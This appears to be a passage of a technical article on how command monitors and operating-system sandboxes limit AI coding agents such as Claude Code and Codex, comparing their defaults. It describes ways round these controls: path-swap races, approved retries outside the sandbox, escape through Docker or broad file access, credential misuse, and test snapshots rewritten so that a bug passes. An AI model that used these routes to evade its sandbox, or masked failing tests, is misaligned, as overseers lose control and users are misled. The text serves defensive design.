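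Li tested this with 1,000 attempts to write a file while another program kept swapping the file's folder for a link that led outside the project. No write landed outside the project, 83 landed inside it, and in the other 917 attempts ShellPlan wrote nothing. Most of those 917 ended in unhandled errors because the folder disappeared during the check. These failures are safe, but they would be annoying in a project where files change often.

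This method protects only the files that ShellPlan opens itself. Pytest opens its own files, so only the operating system can check them as they are opened. The method also doesn't help when a name still leads to the right file but someone has changed the contents, as with the rewritten test script. Jing's monitor compares fingerprints of file contents, but a test run can load hundreds of files that aren't named in the command.

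### The same change in two different tasks

Some test suites compare a program's output with saved files of expected output. When the output changes on purpose, the test runner can rewrite those files to match. Rewriting them is part of the job if a user has asked the agent to change the layout of a sales report. But if the user has asked why the report shows the wrong total, rewriting them hides the bug, because the tests will then treat the wrong total as correct.

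A wanted change and an unwanted one could come from the same command and write the same bytes to disk, so only the user's request shows whether the change is wanted.

The 44 pytest runs in Li's replay raise the same question. Pytest normally saves a small record of its last run, and Python saves compiled copies of the code it loads. If most of the 44 runs changed only files like these, few developers would object to them. The runs count as violations because Li's policy, fixed in advance, permitted pytest but prohibited changes to files. A policy that made an exception for such files would have produced a lower count for the same agent actions.

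### How an operating-system sandbox works

On a modern computer, programs have to request access to files and network connections from the kernel, and a sandbox is a set of limits that the kernel applies to those requests. The agent's software sets the limits before a command starts, and they also apply to every program the command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that the limits cover Git, package managers and test runners.

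If a test tries to write to a folder outside the sandbox's limits, the kernel blocks the write and returns an error. This doesn't require predicting the write from the command's text, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The kernel also resolves the file name as part of opening the file, which avoids the gap that Garfinkel described.

For that reason, Sandlock, a Linux sandbox for agents (Wang and Zheng, 2026), leaves rules about file locations to the kernel. It can inspect a program's arguments before the program starts, but to do this safely it has to freeze every process that could alter them, and it blocks the launch if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng use the arguments only as a signal for tightening other limits, "not a containment boundary", because a hostile program can use a different name.

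On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both sandbox commands with bubblewrap, which can give a command its own view of the file system, with some folders read-only or missing. On macOS, both use the built-in Seatbelt framework. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command has no network connection of its own, so its traffic has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site.

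The defaults differ. The table compares Anthropic's October 2026 documentation with two OpenAI pages from mid-2026, *Agent approvals & security* and the guide to permission profiles.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
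| What stays read-only there | Agent settings, shell startup files, Git's hooks and configuration | Git's data and agent settings |
| Network | New sites normally need approval | Off |
| If the limits can't be enforced | Commands run without a sandbox unless the user changes a setting | Codex refuses to run the command |

Sandboxing varies widely among other agents. Li notes that Roo Code has no built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, found that OpenHands can run commands in containers or on remote machines, and that Gemini CLI has sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows.

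Li tested Codex's read-only sandbox by itself, without any allow rules, on three collections of commands:

- 33 attacks from published advisories
- 55 cases in which inspection tools write files or start programs
- 28 attempts to change project files or Git's own data

None of these commands left a lasting change to the files Li was watching. Each of the eight products' monitors had allowed some of the 55 cases, so for each monitor, the sandbox stopped some file changes that the monitor would have let through. But Li scored the sandbox only on lasting file changes, so a command that started an unwanted program or read a private key would have counted as contained.

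A sandbox can run an agent's commands with little delay. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Wang and Zheng ran pytest, `make` and two other common development tools in it unmodified, and the tools needed only access to their temporary folders. Sandlock also passed all ten of its developers' checks on what it should block or permit, though ten checks are few for a new security tool.

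A sandbox can also make up for a monitor's poor coverage. Claude Code has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking the user for approval, so an agent can run the tests repeatedly. The user then relies mainly on the sandbox's settings to limit what the tests can do.

### Approval should never loosen the sandbox

Li's design rule is that a monitor's approval must never loosen the sandbox. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful commands, the monitor wrongly allows 5, and the sandbox would stop 4 of those. With both in force, one harmful command succeeds. If approval also switches the sandbox off, all five succeed, because the sandbox then covers only commands the monitor hasn't approved.

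Let *m* be the share of harmful commands that the monitor allows, and let *s* be the share of those that the sandbox fails to stop. The share of harmful commands that succeed is *m* × *s* if approved commands still run in the sandbox, but *m* if approval removes it. Even if the monitor makes few mistakes, the user still needs the sandbox for the harmful commands it wrongly allows.

Products connect the two controls because some tools don't work inside a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker and, on macOS, Git connections that use SSH as examples. In Codex, a rule can let a particular command run outside the sandbox, which OpenAI considers often better than giving every command more access. In Claude Code, an agent can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A user who wrote that rule to avoid prompts may not have meant to give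 the command full access.

Often the sandbox only needs to permit one more folder or site, and Anthropic recommends this over taking the whole tool out of the sandbox. When that isn't enough, leaving the sandbox should be a separate decision. Users can add a rule so that Claude Code prompts them before every unsandboxed retry, or turn on a strict mode that disables these retries. In strict mode, an agent that needs Docker has to wait for a person to change the settings.

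ShellPlan never changes the sandbox settings of the software around it. But in Li's live test with Codex, the programs ShellPlan started ran outside Codex's sandbox, under a user account with few privileges. The test is therefore evidence about ShellPlan as a monitor and doesn't show how well a monitor and a sandbox work together.

### What a sandbox leaves open

An agent that edits code needs permission to write in the project, and a sandbox can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one. When Li allowed writes to the project, Codex's sandbox protected Git's data in all 8 test cases and let through all 20 changes to ordinary files, as its settings required. The same settings would let an agent delete a week of unsaved work.

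Version control makes many such mistakes reversible, and OpenAI advises users to commit their work often. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until someone decides whether to keep them. This suits test runs, because the user usually wants only the results and can throw the files away. If the user wants to keep some changes, someone still has to look at them. Sandlock can't hold back network requests, so it can't undo a message that a test has already sent.

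Some changes that a sandbox permits do harm only later. Suppose a sandboxed agent edits a helper file for the tests, and the developer then runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. The edited code runs with all of the developer's access. OpenAI warns of this risk with scripts, build steps and startup files. Claude Code and Codex make some sensitive files read-only, but they can't do that for all of a project's source code, because editing it is the agent's job.

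The protection also depends on the sandbox's settings. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords or keys. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and are subject to the permission rules instead.

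A gap in one of a sandbox's limits can let an agent get around another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Garfinkel adds that a restricted program may be able to get an unrestricted one to act for it. Docker is a current example, because a sandboxed command that can give orders to Docker's background service effectively has access to the whole machine. The kernel could also have a security flaw. Wang and Zheng don't try to protect against that, and recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many different users.

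Useful work often needs the network, which Wang and Zheng call "essential but dangerous". Installing a project's packages usually requires a download, but many test suites can run offline. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex gives the setup stage network access and any secrets the user has provided, then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts. Sandlock can also cut off the network on a developer's own machine when it detects the test runner starting.

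That separation doesn't work for tasks that need a connection and a credential at the same time, such as running tests that use a remote database or publishing a package. A list of permitted sites can limit where the data goes. For its own engineers, OpenAI allows expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But OpenAI acknowledges in its guide to permission profiles that such a list doesn't show whether a permitted site is trustworthy.

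Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved sites. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which is still an experimental feature. With the placeholder, a malicious test can't steal the real credential, but it can still use it in requests to approved sites, for example to delete a database if the credential permits that. Limiting the credential to what the task requires would reduce that risk, but someone has to know what the task requires before the agent starts.
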